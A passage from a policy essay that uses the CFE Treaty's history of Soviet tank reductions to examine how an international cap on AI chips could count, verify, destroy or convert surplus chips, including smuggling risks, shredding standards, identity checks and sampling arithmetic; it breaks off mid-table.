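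Moscow also promised not to turn the transferred weapons into a strategic reserve. It would store tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery separately rather than in sets for military units, so that nobody could quickly equip a division from one depot and send it west. It would tell the other parties where the stored weapons were and how many each depot held.

Foreign inspectors had no right to watch the destruction, but the Soviet Union had to provide "sufficient visible evidence" of it. Both statements use this phrase. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the American and Soviet negotiators of the binding statement explicitly agreed that it meant evidence visible to satellites, or to observation aircraft if a later agreement allowed them. Moscow would announce the locations in advance so that other states knew where to look.

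The two pledges carried different penalties. Violating the binding statement could have entitled other states to withdraw from the treaty. Ford (2020) explains in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* that American officials now call breaching a legal obligation "noncompliance" and failing to keep a political promise "non-adherence", although their early reports used "violation" for both.

Russia, which took over both commitments, complied better with the binding one. SIPRI's figures for March 1997 show that it had reduced all 1,255 weapons that the binding statement required it to remove east of the Urals, but only 61 percent of the 14,500 in the political pledge. Inspectors had no access in either case, so the legal status may have made a difference. But the binding obligation was also less than a tenth the size of the political pledge, which made it much cheaper to fulfil.

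### Open hatches

Russia made little progress from 1992 through 1995. In the autumn of 1995, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not afford to finish on time, and asked for an extension to 1998. He said the weapons posed no threat because bad weather and lack of maintenance had made them useless. Russia put the costs at about DM 30 million, according to Wallner, far less than the hundreds of millions Germany may have spent.

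According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Misses Another CFE Deadline*, Russia had destroyed 1,264 of the 6,000 tanks by the end of 1995, or 21 percent. It had done better with artillery:

| Category | Pledged | Done by end of 1995 | Done by March 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 6,000 | 1,264 (21%) | 2,733 (46%) |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,500 | 685 (46%) | 1,837 (122%) |
| Artillery | 7,000 | 3,453 (49%) | 4,289 (61%) |
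| Total | 14,500 | 5,402 (37%) | 8,859 (61%) |

At the review conference in May 1996, the other parties accepted a new Russian statement that made the job easier. Its text, annexed to the CFE Treaty States Parties' *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996), moved the deadline to 2000 and listed several ways to get credit besides destruction or conversion in view of satellites:

- Russia could leave tanks and armoured vehicles outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open. Before it sent them for scrap, foreign experts could examine a random sample.
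- Experts could visit and count weapons that were already derelict.
- Documents were enough for weapons that Russia had destroyed before it made the statement.
- Russia could transfer weapons to other parties inside the area of application, where they would count toward the recipient's ceiling.

Open hatches let rain and snow into a tank's engine and crew compartment, and a satellite can see that the hatches are open. This method, which Wallner describes as "simple decay", cost almost nothing, but it differed greatly from the treaty's own rules, which specified where to cut each part of a tank.

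In return, the other parties gained visits by foreign experts, which the 1991 pledge had not allowed. The experts could come only by invitation and at their own expense. SIPRI reports that Western teams went to sites beyond the Urals and confirmed that Russia was keeping to the new terms. The number of tanks eliminated more than doubled in the fifteen months to March 1997, though some of that increase may have come from the easier methods rather than faster work.

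Russia could also temporarily substitute up to 2,300 armoured combat vehicles for tanks, provided these were in addition to the 1,500 it had already promised. It still had to eliminate those tanks later, at a pace that depended on their remaining service life and on "the availability of financial resources". The conference chairman formally noted that this phrase did not affect other arms control obligations, presumably to keep other states from using a lack of money as an excuse.

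These substitutions helped Russia meet the 2000 deadline. In June 2003 it announced that the elimination of the tanks was also complete. *Conventional arms control* (Lachowski and Sjögren, 2004) gives the final count as 6,064, of which Kazakhstan had scrapped 230. NATO governments welcomed the announcement, which came seven and a half years after the original deadline.

Russia therefore eventually kept a promise that nobody could legally enforce. The other parties had accepted weaker proof, a later date and, for a time, vehicles of the wrong type. They could be patient because Russia was poor and relations were fairly good. Rivals in a race to build advanced AI would find it harder to wait seven years.

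### What a stored tank is worth

Renner noted in 1996 that governments short of money were tempted to store surplus weapons or let them decay instead of dismantling them. Russia kept thousands of old tanks in storage, many outdoors, and has used them to replace its losses since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

*Equipment losses in Russia's war on Ukraine mount* (2024), published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, estimates that Russia had lost more than 3,000 tanks by February 2024, about as many as it had in active service before the invasion. It also estimates that Russia took at least 1,180 tanks and about 2,470 infantry fighting vehicles and troop carriers out of storage during 2023. Some of the tanks returned to service are T-62s, which the Soviet Union introduced in the early 1960s.

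General Kharchenko's claim that weather had made stored weapons useless now looks doubtful as a general rule. A state with workshops, money and an urgent need can repair many vehicles that have stood outside for decades, though not all, and mechanics take parts from some to fix others. Tanks left with their hatches open were probably in worse condition than most.

At the 2023 rate, the 6,064 tanks destroyed under the pledge would have been about five years' supply. That figure overstates their value, because Russia presumably scrapped its worst tanks first. But the destroyed tanks could not return to service, while some of the tanks that Russia moved east and never had to destroy may have returned.

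AI chips would keep better in storage than tanks. A chip kept dry has no engine to rust, and its owner could reinstall it in days if a data centre had room. It would lose value as better chips came out, but this might happen more slowly than it does today if the agreement also restricted new chips.

### Where does a chip count?

The treaty could limit tanks by location because a tank has to be near a battle to affect it. Tanks in Siberia were a smaller threat to Germany than tanks in Poland, and bringing them back would have taken many trains and probably given NATO some warning. But a chip in another country can do the same work as one at home, because its users reach it over a network.

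A tank is usually owned and used by the state where it is located. An AI chip can easily have an owner in one state, sit in a second and be used from a third, so the drafters of a cap would have to choose whether to count chips by location, ownership or use.

Counting chips by **location** makes inspection easiest, since the host government can let inspectors into the building. But if the agreement counted only chips on the parties' territory, companies could move chips to a country outside the agreement and keep using them. Counting by **ownership** would cover these chips, but a company could sell them to a foreign partner and rent them back. Counting by **use** is closest to what the parties would want to control, but is the hardest to check because a chip's customer can change from one hour to the next.

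A workable rule would probably need at least two of these. Each party could count every chip on its territory and every chip its companies own abroad, and forbid its companies from renting large amounts of computing power from countries outside the agreement. If two parties had a claim to the same chip, one would need to accept it in writing, as CFE states did when they took over an ally's weapons. Otherwise both might leave it out of their counts, as the Soviet Union's successors did with hundreds of tanks.

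Selling chips to states outside the agreement would be a bigger problem than the CFE parties' exports of surplus weapons, because a company that sells a chip can still pay to use it remotely, whereas Hungary lost the use of a tank it sold to a distant country. An agreement could let owners take a sold chip off the register only if the buyer's government had accepted the same limits. That would give other countries a reason to join, since the few firms that design AI chips and make their memory are mostly based in countries that any serious agreement would have to include.

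Governments would also want exemptions. They might not want foreign inspectors to see the AI chips used by their armed forces, intelligence agencies and national laboratories. An agreement could follow the June 1991 settlement by counting chips regardless of who held them and requiring any exemption to name the organisation and the number and type of chips. A general exemption for "national security" would encourage governments to reassign chips to their armed forces, much as the Soviet Union reassigned its motor rifle divisions.

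### Moving chips is easy, running them is harder

In a data centre, 40,000 of Nvidia's current GPUs fill about 560 racks. A company could move the racks by lorry and aircraft in far less time than the Soviet army needed to move 57,000 heavy weapons.

Export controls give some idea of how well governments can track chips across borders. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips.

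The estimate's range matters as much as its middle. The upper end is more than ten times the lower end, even though these products are among the most closely watched in world trade.

Smuggling figures are an imperfect guide to what would happen under an agreement. China's government has little reason to help the United States enforce its export controls. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to register their chips, and they could compare their records with those of the manufacturers. However, the party hiding chips might be a government, which has far more resources than a smuggling ring and can keep investigators out.

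The new location would also need electricity and cooling, and few buildings can spare the 100 megawatts that so many chips would use. An owner could store the chips in an ordinary warehouse, but could not use them for a large training run until a suitable data centre was ready. Inspectors might therefore do better to watch for large power connections outside the declared sites than to search for the chips. Smaller groups of chips would be harder to find this way.

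### What a satellite can see

NATO governments could learn a fair amount from satellites about the tanks east of the Urals. A tank is several metres long and usually stands outdoors, so an analyst can count the hulls in a depot and see when they have been cut up or moved. In recent years, independent analysts have used commercial satellite images to track how Russia's tank depots have emptied.

AI chips are used indoors. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, and images of its cooling equipment may indicate whether it is running. If the cooling stops, the owner may have destroyed the chips, switched them off or moved them, and the satellite images would look the same in each case.

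Scrapping chips outdoors would not make their destruction much easier to verify by satellite. A pile of broken circuit boards could come from AI chips or ordinary servers, and satellite images would not show serial numbers. A pledge based on "sufficient visible evidence" would therefore require evidence visible to people or cameras on the site. Two governments willing to reduce their chip stocks but not to admit inspectors could not rely on the arrangement NATO accepted for the Urals.

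Satellites left some uncertainty about tanks too. When the Soviet Union handed over its figures in November 1990, American officials thought that between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons were missing. By January 1991, after comparing the figures with what Moscow had disclosed about its transfers, US intelligence put the discrepancy at probably 2,000 to 3,000. Even after nearly two years of negotiations and decades of watching the Soviet army, the discrepancy was still about 3 or 4 percent of the weapons the Soviet Union had declared.

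### Why hidden chips matter more after a deep cut

An error of a few percent is tolerable if both sides keep most of what they have, but it can be decisive if they keep very little.

Suppose that two sides start with equal stocks of chips and each agrees to cut a fraction *f*. An honest side is left with 1 − *f* of its original stock. A side that keeps its full allowance and also hides a share *h* of its original stock has 1 − *f* + *h*. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the cheating side's advantage:

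*advantage = 1 + h ÷ (1 − f)*

If a cheater hides 5 percent of its chips, it ends up with 1.1 times as many as its rival after a 50 percent cut, 1.5 times as many after a 90 percent cut, and 6 times as many after a 99 percent cut.

| Size of the cut | Advantage with 1.5% hidden | Advantage with 5% hidden | Advantage with 10% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
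| 99% | 2.5 | 6 | 11 |

The first of these columns uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of the share of existing chips that two cooperating governments would fail to find. The figures are slightly lower if each side cuts a fraction of its declared chips instead of coming down to a fixed number, because hiding chips then also reduces the cheater's legal allowance. With 5 percent hidden, the three results become 1.05, 1.45 and 5.95.

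The formula can also be turned around to show how good the counting has to be. To keep the advantage below some level *a*, the hidden share must satisfy:

*h < (a − 1) × (1 − f)*

If negotiators could accept an advantage of 10 percent, they could allow a country to hide up to 5 percent of its original chips when stocks are cut by half, 1 percent when they are cut by 90 percent, and 0.1 percent when they are cut by 99 percent. For a country that started with five million chips, 0.1 percent is 5,000, about as many as in the Texas case.

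An equal ceiling is riskier for the country that starts with fewer chips, because the other country can hide more. Suppose one country has five million chips, the other has one million, and both accept a ceiling of 500,000. If each hides 5 percent of its original stock, the first ends up with 750,000 and the second with 550,000.

The total number of chips left matters as well as the ratio between the two sides. After a 99 percent cut, a cheater with six times its rival's chips still has only 6 percent of what it started with, so other things being equal, it would develop AI more slowly than it could have without the agreement. A government that mainly feared losing a military contest would focus on the ratio and prefer shallow cuts. One that mainly feared anyone building a dangerous AI system would care more about the total, and might prefer deep cuts even if the other side cheated a little.

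The same arithmetic applies to the weapons beyond the Urals. After the pledge, Moscow could still keep up to 10,400 more tanks there than if it had moved none. Its ceiling in Europe was 13,150, so bringing them all back would have given it nearly 1.8 times its permitted number. The other parties at least knew about these tanks, and many were with units that needed them in Asia. A secret stock of chips would be harder to plan for.

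### Freezing transfers when talks begin

States could lower their liabilities under the CFE Treaty by moving weapons out of its reach during the twenty months of negotiations, but not after signing, because the treaty counted holdings from signature onward.

An agreement on chips could base liabilities on holdings at a date before signature. Governments might announce, on the day talks began, that all chips then on their territory or owned by their companies would count toward their liabilities, even if the chips were later moved. If the CFE negotiators had used the Soviet figures for July 1988, the Soviet tank liability would have been about 28,400, minus any tanks the country could prove it had destroyed, and sending tanks to Siberia would not have lowered it.

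An early counting date would disrupt trade less than a ban on moving chips. Companies ship and resell chips all the time, and few governments would stop this trade for two years for talks that might fail. With a counting date, a company could still sell chips abroad, but its government would remain responsible for them until another party accepted them. Sellers would only have to report transfers, and governments could later check these reports against manufacturers' records.

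Either rule would deal with owners who moved, sold or reassigned chips openly, as the Soviet Union did with its weapons. But they would not help with chips already missing from the records when talks began, and they would not stop a company from renting chips that had always been abroad or a country outside the talks from buying new ones.

The date would also be hard to keep secret. Governments usually discuss for months whether to negotiate, and the two sides in the CFE talks spent nearly two years agreeing on a mandate. Chip owners who expected a freeze could move their chips during that time. The drafters could set the date some months before the announcement, as tax authorities sometimes do, if sales and shipping records for the earlier period were good enough to show who held which chips.

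## What would count as destroying an AI chip?

Both published draft agreements leave the methods for destroying AI chips to an annex that has not been written. The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* is a useful model for it. Like the protocol, the annex could begin with a general standard, perhaps that after destruction nobody can use the chip, or any important part of it, to train or run AI models.

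### Which parts to destroy

The logic die, which does the calculations, is the part that most clearly must be destroyed. Only a few factories can make advanced logic dies, and nobody can repair a cracked one.

The stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the logic die are a harder case. They are the most expensive part of the chip, so an owner would want to save them. But if someone could fit the salvaged memory to new logic dies, destroying the old dies would achieve much less.

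Smugglers reportedly do something similar already, attaching Samsung and SK hynix memory to deliberately useless processors so that the package passes export rules as a low-end chip, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* (November 2026). Workshops in Shenzhen then heat the packages and pry the memory off. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* described an earlier version, in which a packaging firm joined the memory to a cheap logic die. SemiAnalysis suspected the firm of using weak, low-temperature solder to make the memory easy to remove.

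Genuine AI chips aren't designed to be taken apart like this, so salvaging their memory would be harder and would ruin some of the stacks. The analysis firm TechInsights did extract a stack from an Nvidia B300 to study the stack's structure, as it reports in *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, but this does not show that the memory would have worked in another chip.

Salvaged memory would be most valuable to a country that cannot make enough of its own. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and still 11 times as much in 2028. Five million H100s contain 400 million gigabytes of this memory, as much as 1.4 million of Nvidia's newest GPUs. The H100s' memory would not fit those GPUs, which use a later type, but a company could design a chip around it. The memory in SemiAnalysis's account was already at least a generation behind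 the best.

The annex should therefore require owners to destroy both the logic dies and the memory stacks. Letting owners salvage the memory for use in chips on the register would preserve a lot of value, but inspectors would then have to track the stacks as well as the chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have eight stacks each, so five million chips would add 40 million stacks to the register.

### Which parts to keep

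CFE states could keep any part of a weapon that the protocol did not name. A similar rule for chips might divide up the contents of a data centre like this:

| Part | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Destroy | They do the calculating, and few factories can replace them |
| High-bandwidth memory | Destroy | It could go into new AI chips |
| Interposer (the wiring layer under the dies) | Destroy with the package | It has little use on its own |
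| Switches that link AI chips within a rack | Destroy or register | They would make hidden chips more useful |
| Ordinary processors and plug-in memory | Keep | They work in ordinary servers |
| Power supplies, cooling and racks | Keep | They do no calculating |

A rule that required owners to shred whole servers would gain little and meet a lot of resistance, because owners would want to keep the parts they could reuse. Google has been recovering DDR4, an older type of plug-in memory, from retired servers and connecting it to new AI servers, according to XenoSpectrum's *退役サーバーからDDR4を回収 Googleがメモリ供給防衛へ踏み込む* (2026). Nikhil Cherian, who oversees supply-chain infrastructure at Google's parent company, described the practice at a trade fair in Taiwan in September 2026. The fair's organisers put high-performance memory at more than 75 percent of the component cost of an AI server. Phone makers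 are also melting memory off old devices and soldering it into new budget phones, as Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage spurs smartphone makers to melt used memory off old devices* reports.

If the agreement collapsed, an owner who had kept a data centre's power and cooling equipment could start again as soon as new chips arrived. Destroying that equipment too would lengthen the delay, because connecting 100 megawatts of power can take years, but it would also prevent the owner from using the building for anything else.

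The annex would also need a version of the CFE rule that each weapon had to arrive as a complete assembly. Owners should have to present the whole package, with every logic die and memory stack the register lists for it. Otherwise, they could remove the memory first, or cut apart a chip with two logic dies and claim credit for destroying two chips.

### Standards for destroying data

The main American standards for destroying electronics come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Both sets are designed to prevent data recovery, which is different from stopping the hardware from working.

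The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) describes three levels of treatment. Clearing a device means overwriting its data with ordinary commands. Purging makes the data unrecoverable even in an advanced laboratory, but may leave the device usable. Destroying also makes the data unrecoverable, and leaves the device unable to store data. The draft's five ways to destroy a device are disintegrating, burning, melting, pulverising and shredding it. It warns that bending a device, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can still read. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) completed the final version that September.

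The draft advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because devices now store so much in so little space and some are made of harder materials. This is a good reason not to shred a disk that holds state secrets, since a fragment may still contain readable data. It matters much less for a logic die, because a fragment of one cannot run a model.

NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires users to disintegrate solid-state devices in an approved machine or burn them at more than 500°C. For types of memory that lose their contents without power, however, users only have to disconnect the power, including any backup batteries, and wait an hour.

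Both the memory stacks and the fast memory inside the logic die are of these types. An owner could meet the manual's requirements for that memory by unplugging an AI chip for an hour, and then plug it back in. A certificate of data destruction would therefore be no evidence that the chip no longer worked. Conversely, NIST notes that degaussing, which exposes a device to a strong magnetic field, can break some devices without erasing their data.

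A treaty could still set a maximum particle size, as the NSA does for some materials. The NSA's limits are 2 millimetres for magnetic tape, 5 millimetres for pulped paper and 50 millimetres for the screens of old monitors. For solid-state devices, its manual refers users to a list of machines the agency has evaluated.

The right limit on fragment size for AI chips depends on the smallest part that has to be broken. A large logic die is nearly 30 millimetres across, but a memory stack is only about 10. A limit of 10 millimetres might let some stacks through almost whole. A limit of 5 millimetres would break every stack and cut a large logic die into more than 30 pieces. A limit of 2 millimetres would wear out the machines faster without making the chip any less usable.

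### Shredding, crushing, melting or disabling

A good method of destruction should be irreversible, visible to an inspector and cheap. Shredding does best overall:

| Method | Irreversible? | Visible to an inspector? | Cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding to 5 mm | Yes | Yes, the inspector can sieve the debris | Yes |
| Crushing | Yes for the logic die, less certain for the memory | Partly | Yes |
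| Burning at just over 500°C | Probably | No, the dies may look intact | Fairly |
| Melting in a smelter | Yes | The inspector sees only what goes in | Yes, if a smelter is nearby |
| Electrical disabling | Uncertain | No | Very |

An inspector could check shredding by passing the debris through a sieve with 5-millimetre holes, without knowing how the chip works. The CFE parties accepted a size limit for the pieces produced by Germany's crushing machine, though that limit was much larger.

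**Crushing** resembles the treaty's wrecking ball method. Silicon is brittle, so a press would almost certainly crack the logic die, but some of the memory stacks beside it might survive if the press were badly aimed. An inspector would have to remove the package's metal lid and examine every stack, which takes longer than sieving.

The effect of **heat** depends on the temperature. Solder melts at a little over 200°C, so workshops salvage memory by heating it gently. Burning a chip at 500°C would probably ruin its circuits, but silicon does not melt until about 1,400°C, so the inspector might be left with dies that look undamaged. Copper smelters, which already take old circuit boards, would leave nothing to reuse or examine, so the inspector would have to be sure of what went into the furnace.

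**Electrical disabling** is the cheapest method, since an owner could do it to thousands of chips without removing them from their racks. The owner could send a command that burns out tiny fuses in the logic die, or apply too high a voltage. But the inspector would see only a chip that does not start, and could not rule out that a secret command would revive it. Nvidia once sold cards for mining cryptocurrency with part of their memory locked. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that a software change gives owners of one $250 model access to 64 gigabytes of it. Nvidia presumably did not design that lock to withstand a government, so a burnt-out fuse might be harder to reverse. Even so, destroying only the logic die would leave the memory for salvage.

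The annex could make shredding the standard method and let owners sell the debris to a smelter, which would recover the copper and gold. It could also let owners send chips to a smelter without shredding them, if inspectors watched each load from the data centre to the furnace. It would be sensible to disable the chips electrically first, so that they would be less useful to anyone who stole them on the way.

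The list of methods would need regular review. The NSA warns that some ways of destroying hard drives are no longer acceptable because the drives have changed. Chip designs also change quickly, and a future package might have memory stacks small enough to pass through a 5-millimetre sieve. A technical body for AI chips would therefore need the power not only to add methods, as the Joint Consultative Group did, but also to remove them.

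### Is it the chip on the register?

A CFE inspector could recognise a tank by sight. An AI chip is a flat package a few centimetres across, and a worthless copy can look just like it. A state that wanted to keep its chips could shred copies instead, and the debris would look like that of real chips.

In 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged a similar fraud when it charged three people with diverting American AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. The indictment alleges that the real servers had already gone to China when the defendants set up thousands of dummies in warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. It also alleges that, before an inspection by the U.S. Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number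 stickers, then moved them to the dummies.

Inspectors could use four kinds of check, each of which catches a different kind of fake.

**Serial numbers** are the cheapest way to identify chips. Inspectors would compare the number on each package with the register and with the manufacturer's sales records. This would catch mistakes and careless fraud, but the New York case suggests that a sticker doesn't prove what it is attached to. A seal that inspectors attached, and that broke when removed, would work better than a label the owner had printed.

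**Cryptographic identity** is much harder to copy. The manufacturer puts a secret number, called a private key, into each chip and publishes a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector uses the public key to check the signature. Nvidia has built such keys into its AI chips since the H100 so that customers can confirm their hardware is genuine.

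This check has several weaknesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses using such keys to prove where a chip is, and warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A state that extracted a real chip's key could also put it into a cheap dummy, shred the dummy and keep the chip. Or a dummy could relay the inspector's message by radio to a real chip elsewhere and send back the chip's answer, so inspectors would have to do the test in a shielded room. China might also suspect that an American manufacturer had issued extra keys to help the US government, or the United States might suspect the same of a Chinese manufacturer and its government.

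A **test run** does not require trusting the manufacturer. Inspectors would give the chip a large calculation with random inputs and time it. They would also fill its memory with random data and read it back. A dummy could not do this, and an older or weaker chip would take too long. Inspectors would want both the test and the key, because the test shows that the item is a working chip of the right type and the key shows which chip it is.

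If a chip does not start, inspectors could X-ray it and compare the number and position of its dies with those of a chip they know to be real. But an X-ray cannot show whether the chip ever worked. Chip factories throw away many dies that fail testing, and a state could package these rejects to look exactly like real chips that had broken.

All these checks have to happen before the chip reaches the shredder. The NSA's procedure for secret data would interfere with them, because users remove labels first, destroy devices in bulk and mix the debris. A company that did the same could leave inspectors with fragments and no record of where they came from. If inspectors checked the chips first and then watched them until they entered the shredder, it would not matter what the company did with the debris.

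### What owners would want to hide

Owners would worry about inspectors seeing their data, including the AI models on their chips. The hour without power would help by clearing the chip's working memory. The owner could then restart the chip, disconnected from the rest of the network, with software that both sides had examined. Storage drives would stay with the owner.

X-rays could also expose design secrets to competitors, because they show how the manufacturer arranged and connected the dies. This is a weak objection to X-raying chips on open sale, since anyone can buy one and take it apart. TechInsights, for example, used X-rays, electron microscopes and cross-sections to describe the entire memory stack from the B300.

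The objection is stronger for chips a company makes only for its own use or a government orders for secret work. For these, a machine could compare the X-ray with a stored image and show the inspector only a green or red light. Arms control researchers have proposed similar devices for nuclear warheads. Both sides would have to trust the machine, and the host might rig it to show green every time, so they would probably need to build it together and test it on known fakes.

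Some information would leak whatever the precautions. Timed tests would reveal how fast the chips run, and the number of broken chips would reveal how reliable they are. A government might object to this even for chips it was about to destroy, because it would probably still be using others of the same type.

### Five million chips in 40 months

A state that had to destroy five million chips within the CFE Treaty's 40-month reduction period would need to destroy about 4,100 a day, seven days a week. The CFE parties together reduced about 50,000 weapons in the same time, or about 41 a day.

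The rate is 100 times higher, but a chip is tiny compared with a tank, which workers needed cutting torches and cranes to take apart. A single shredder that took one chip package every ten seconds could shred 4,100 in less than 12 hours. If checking and shredding cost $100 a chip, the total for five million H100s would be $500 million, or about 0.3 percent of what the chips would have cost in 2025.

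Checking the chips' identities would take longer, but inspectors could do much of it before anyone unplugged the racks. A day's quota would fill 57 of Nvidia's current racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. If testing a rack took ten minutes, one team could test all 57 in nine and a half hours. Older chips usually come in servers of eight, so the same quota would fill more than 500 servers. Testing these one by one would take 85 hours at ten minutes each, so inspectors would need to test about nine at a time to finish in the same working day.

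One batch might then go as follows:

1. The owner sends inspectors a list of the chips by serial number, marking any that are broken.
2. Workers cut the power for an hour and restart the chips with the agreed software.
3. Inspectors check every working chip's key and choose some at random for a full test.
4. Inspectors seal the chips, and cameras follow them from the rack to a shredder in the same building.
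5. Inspectors count the packages into the shredder and sieve the debris.
6. The technical body removes the chips from the register and publishes their keys as retired.

The last step would help catch cheating later. If a chip with a retired key turned up in another data centre, inspectors would know that someone had shredded a fake in its place.

### How many to test

Inspectors would not need to give every chip a full test. If a share *p* of a large batch is fake and inspectors test *n* chips at random:

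*chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 1 percent of the chips in a batch are fake, testing 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The number of tests needed is about the same for a batch of 50,000 chips as for one of five million.

| Share that is fake | Fakes among five million chips | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
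|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250,000 | about 60 |
| 1% | 50,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 500 | about 30,000 |

Ten full tests a day would add up to about 12,000 over the 40 months, which would give a 95 percent chance of catching a state that had replaced only 1,200 of its five million chips with fakes. The state could not improve its odds by putting them all in a few batches, because those batches would be much more likely to fail.

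The calculation assumes that the owner cannot predict which chips inspectors will pick, so inspectors must choose only after the owner has submitted the list. It also assumes that the test catches every fake. If it caught only half, inspectors would need twice as many tests. Inspectors who find one fake will not know how many others there are, so the annex should specify what happens next, such as a full test of every chip in that batch and in the owner's next few batches.

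Sampling also tells inspectors nothing about chips that were never on the register.

### Why owners should declare broken chips

Scher and colleagues propose counting a broken chip as a working one until its destruction is certified. If owners of five million chips could instead remove 5 percent a year from the register by reporting them broken, inspectors would lose track of 250,000 chips a year, more than the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024.

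A chip that does not work may be repairable. The fault could be in the circuit board, a solder joint or the power supply rather than the chip package. If one memory stack has failed, the others may still be worth salvaging.

Broken chips also complicate the sampling. If 2 percent of a batch were real but broken, a sample of 300 would include about six chips that could not pass a test run, and inspectors could not easily tell them from fakes. If owners had to list broken chips in advance, they would need to explain any other chip that failed its test. Inspectors could then X-ray every chip on the broken list and compare its serial number and seal with earlier records.

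An owner who has to declare broken chips should also get credit for destroying them. As under the CFE Treaty, the credit should cover only items declared at the start. Otherwise, a state could buy broken chips abroad and shred those instead of its surplus.

Packaged rejects are harder to catch, since they would pass an X-ray and nobody would expect them to run. The best defence is probably to check each chip's key and seal the chip when it is first registered, while nearly all the chips still work. A state passing off a reject as a broken chip would then have to forge the seal as well. Negotiators could also cap the credit for broken chips, as the CFE Treaty capped credit for accidents at 1.5 percent of a state's ceiling. A 1.5 percent cap would probably be too low for chips that run day and night for 40 months.

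### Designs and factories remain

Shredding a chip leaves its design files and the factories that made it intact, so the owner could order another the next day if the agreement allowed it.

The faster a country could make new chips, the sooner the effect would end. The Council on Foreign Relations used a deliberately high assumption of 800,000 chips for Huawei's production in 2025. At that rate, China would need more than six years to replace five million chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

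If the agreement collapsed after each side had destroyed the same number of chips, the United States and its allies could rebuild much faster than China. China would have good reason to ask for limits on factories as well, or for the right to keep its salvaged memory.

Trained AI models would also survive, because they are files. A state that had destroyed most of its chips could still run its best existing models on the rest, though for fewer users at a time.

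## Could surplus chips be converted instead of destroyed?

The CFE Treaty let states turn some surplus tanks and armoured vehicles into civilian machines such as bulldozers and fire engines. Owners of AI chips would have a stronger reason to ask for a similar option. A state that owned five million H100s and accepted a ceiling of three million would have two million surplus chips, which would have cost about $62 billion in 2025. Nearly all of them could do useful civilian work. But a chip can do that work without being rebuilt, so its owner could easily switch it back to its previous use.

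### From tank to bulldozer

Section VIII of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* allowed states to convert only nine types of vehicle. Six were tanks: the Soviet T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64 and T-72, and the West German Leopard 1. The other three were the BMP-1, BTR-60 and OT-64, all armoured combat vehicles from the Warsaw Pact. Britain, France and the United States used none of these types, so they could not convert any of their vehicles.

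Each converted vehicle had to serve one of 14 purposes:

- **Building and mining:** bulldozers, cranes, quarry vehicles and vehicles for crushing minerals
- **Hauling:** general-purpose prime movers (heavy tractors), tracked ice-breaking prime movers and transport vehicles
- **Emergencies:** fire-fighting, rescue and casualty evacuation vehicles
- **Energy and environment:** mobile power units, oil rig vehicles, vehicles for cleaning up oil and chemical spills, and "environmental vehicles"

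An army could use several of these vehicles. The American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis*, acknowledges this but adds that the negotiators clearly understood them to be for civilian use only. The protocol also barred states from putting converted vehicles into service with their conventional armed forces.

Before converting a tank, workers had to disable its gun and remove its turret, much as they did when scrapping one. They then had to cut away the top of the hull from the sloping front plate to the middle of the turret opening, along with at least 200 millimetres of the side armour (100 for the T-64 and T-72) and at least the upper third of the front plate. On armoured combat vehicles, they removed the roof over the crew compartment and at least 300 millimetres of the surrounding armour.

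The vehicle lost its gun and much of its armour, but workers did not have to cut out the final drives, so it could still move, as a bulldozer needs to.

### Where the caps came from

A state could convert tanks numbering up to 5.7 percent of its tank ceiling, with a maximum of 750. For armoured combat vehicles, the limit was 15 percent of the ceiling, with a maximum of 3,000. If the percentage came to fewer than 150 vehicles in either category, the state could still convert 150.

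The Soviet ceilings explain these numbers. Koulik and Kokoski list them as 13,150 tanks and 20,000 armoured combat vehicles:

*0.057 × 13,150 = 749.6*

*0.15 × 20,000 = 3,000*

The treaty would have allowed a single country up to 13,300 tanks, but 5.7 percent of that is 758, which is not a round number. The percentage fits the lower level that the Warsaw Pact states had agreed for the Soviet Union two weeks before the signing. The negotiators therefore probably chose round numbers for the Soviet Union first and then expressed them as percentages. According to the American commentary, the Soviet Union was the main supporter of conversion.

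No other Warsaw Pact member had a high enough tank ceiling for 5.7 percent to exceed 150, so each of them could convert 150. The United States had 1,898 tanks to cut but owned none of the listed types. Among the states that did own them, these four had the most tanks to cut (numbers rounded down):

| State | Tanks to cut | Could convert | Share | Armoured combat vehicles to cut | Could convert | Share |
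|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
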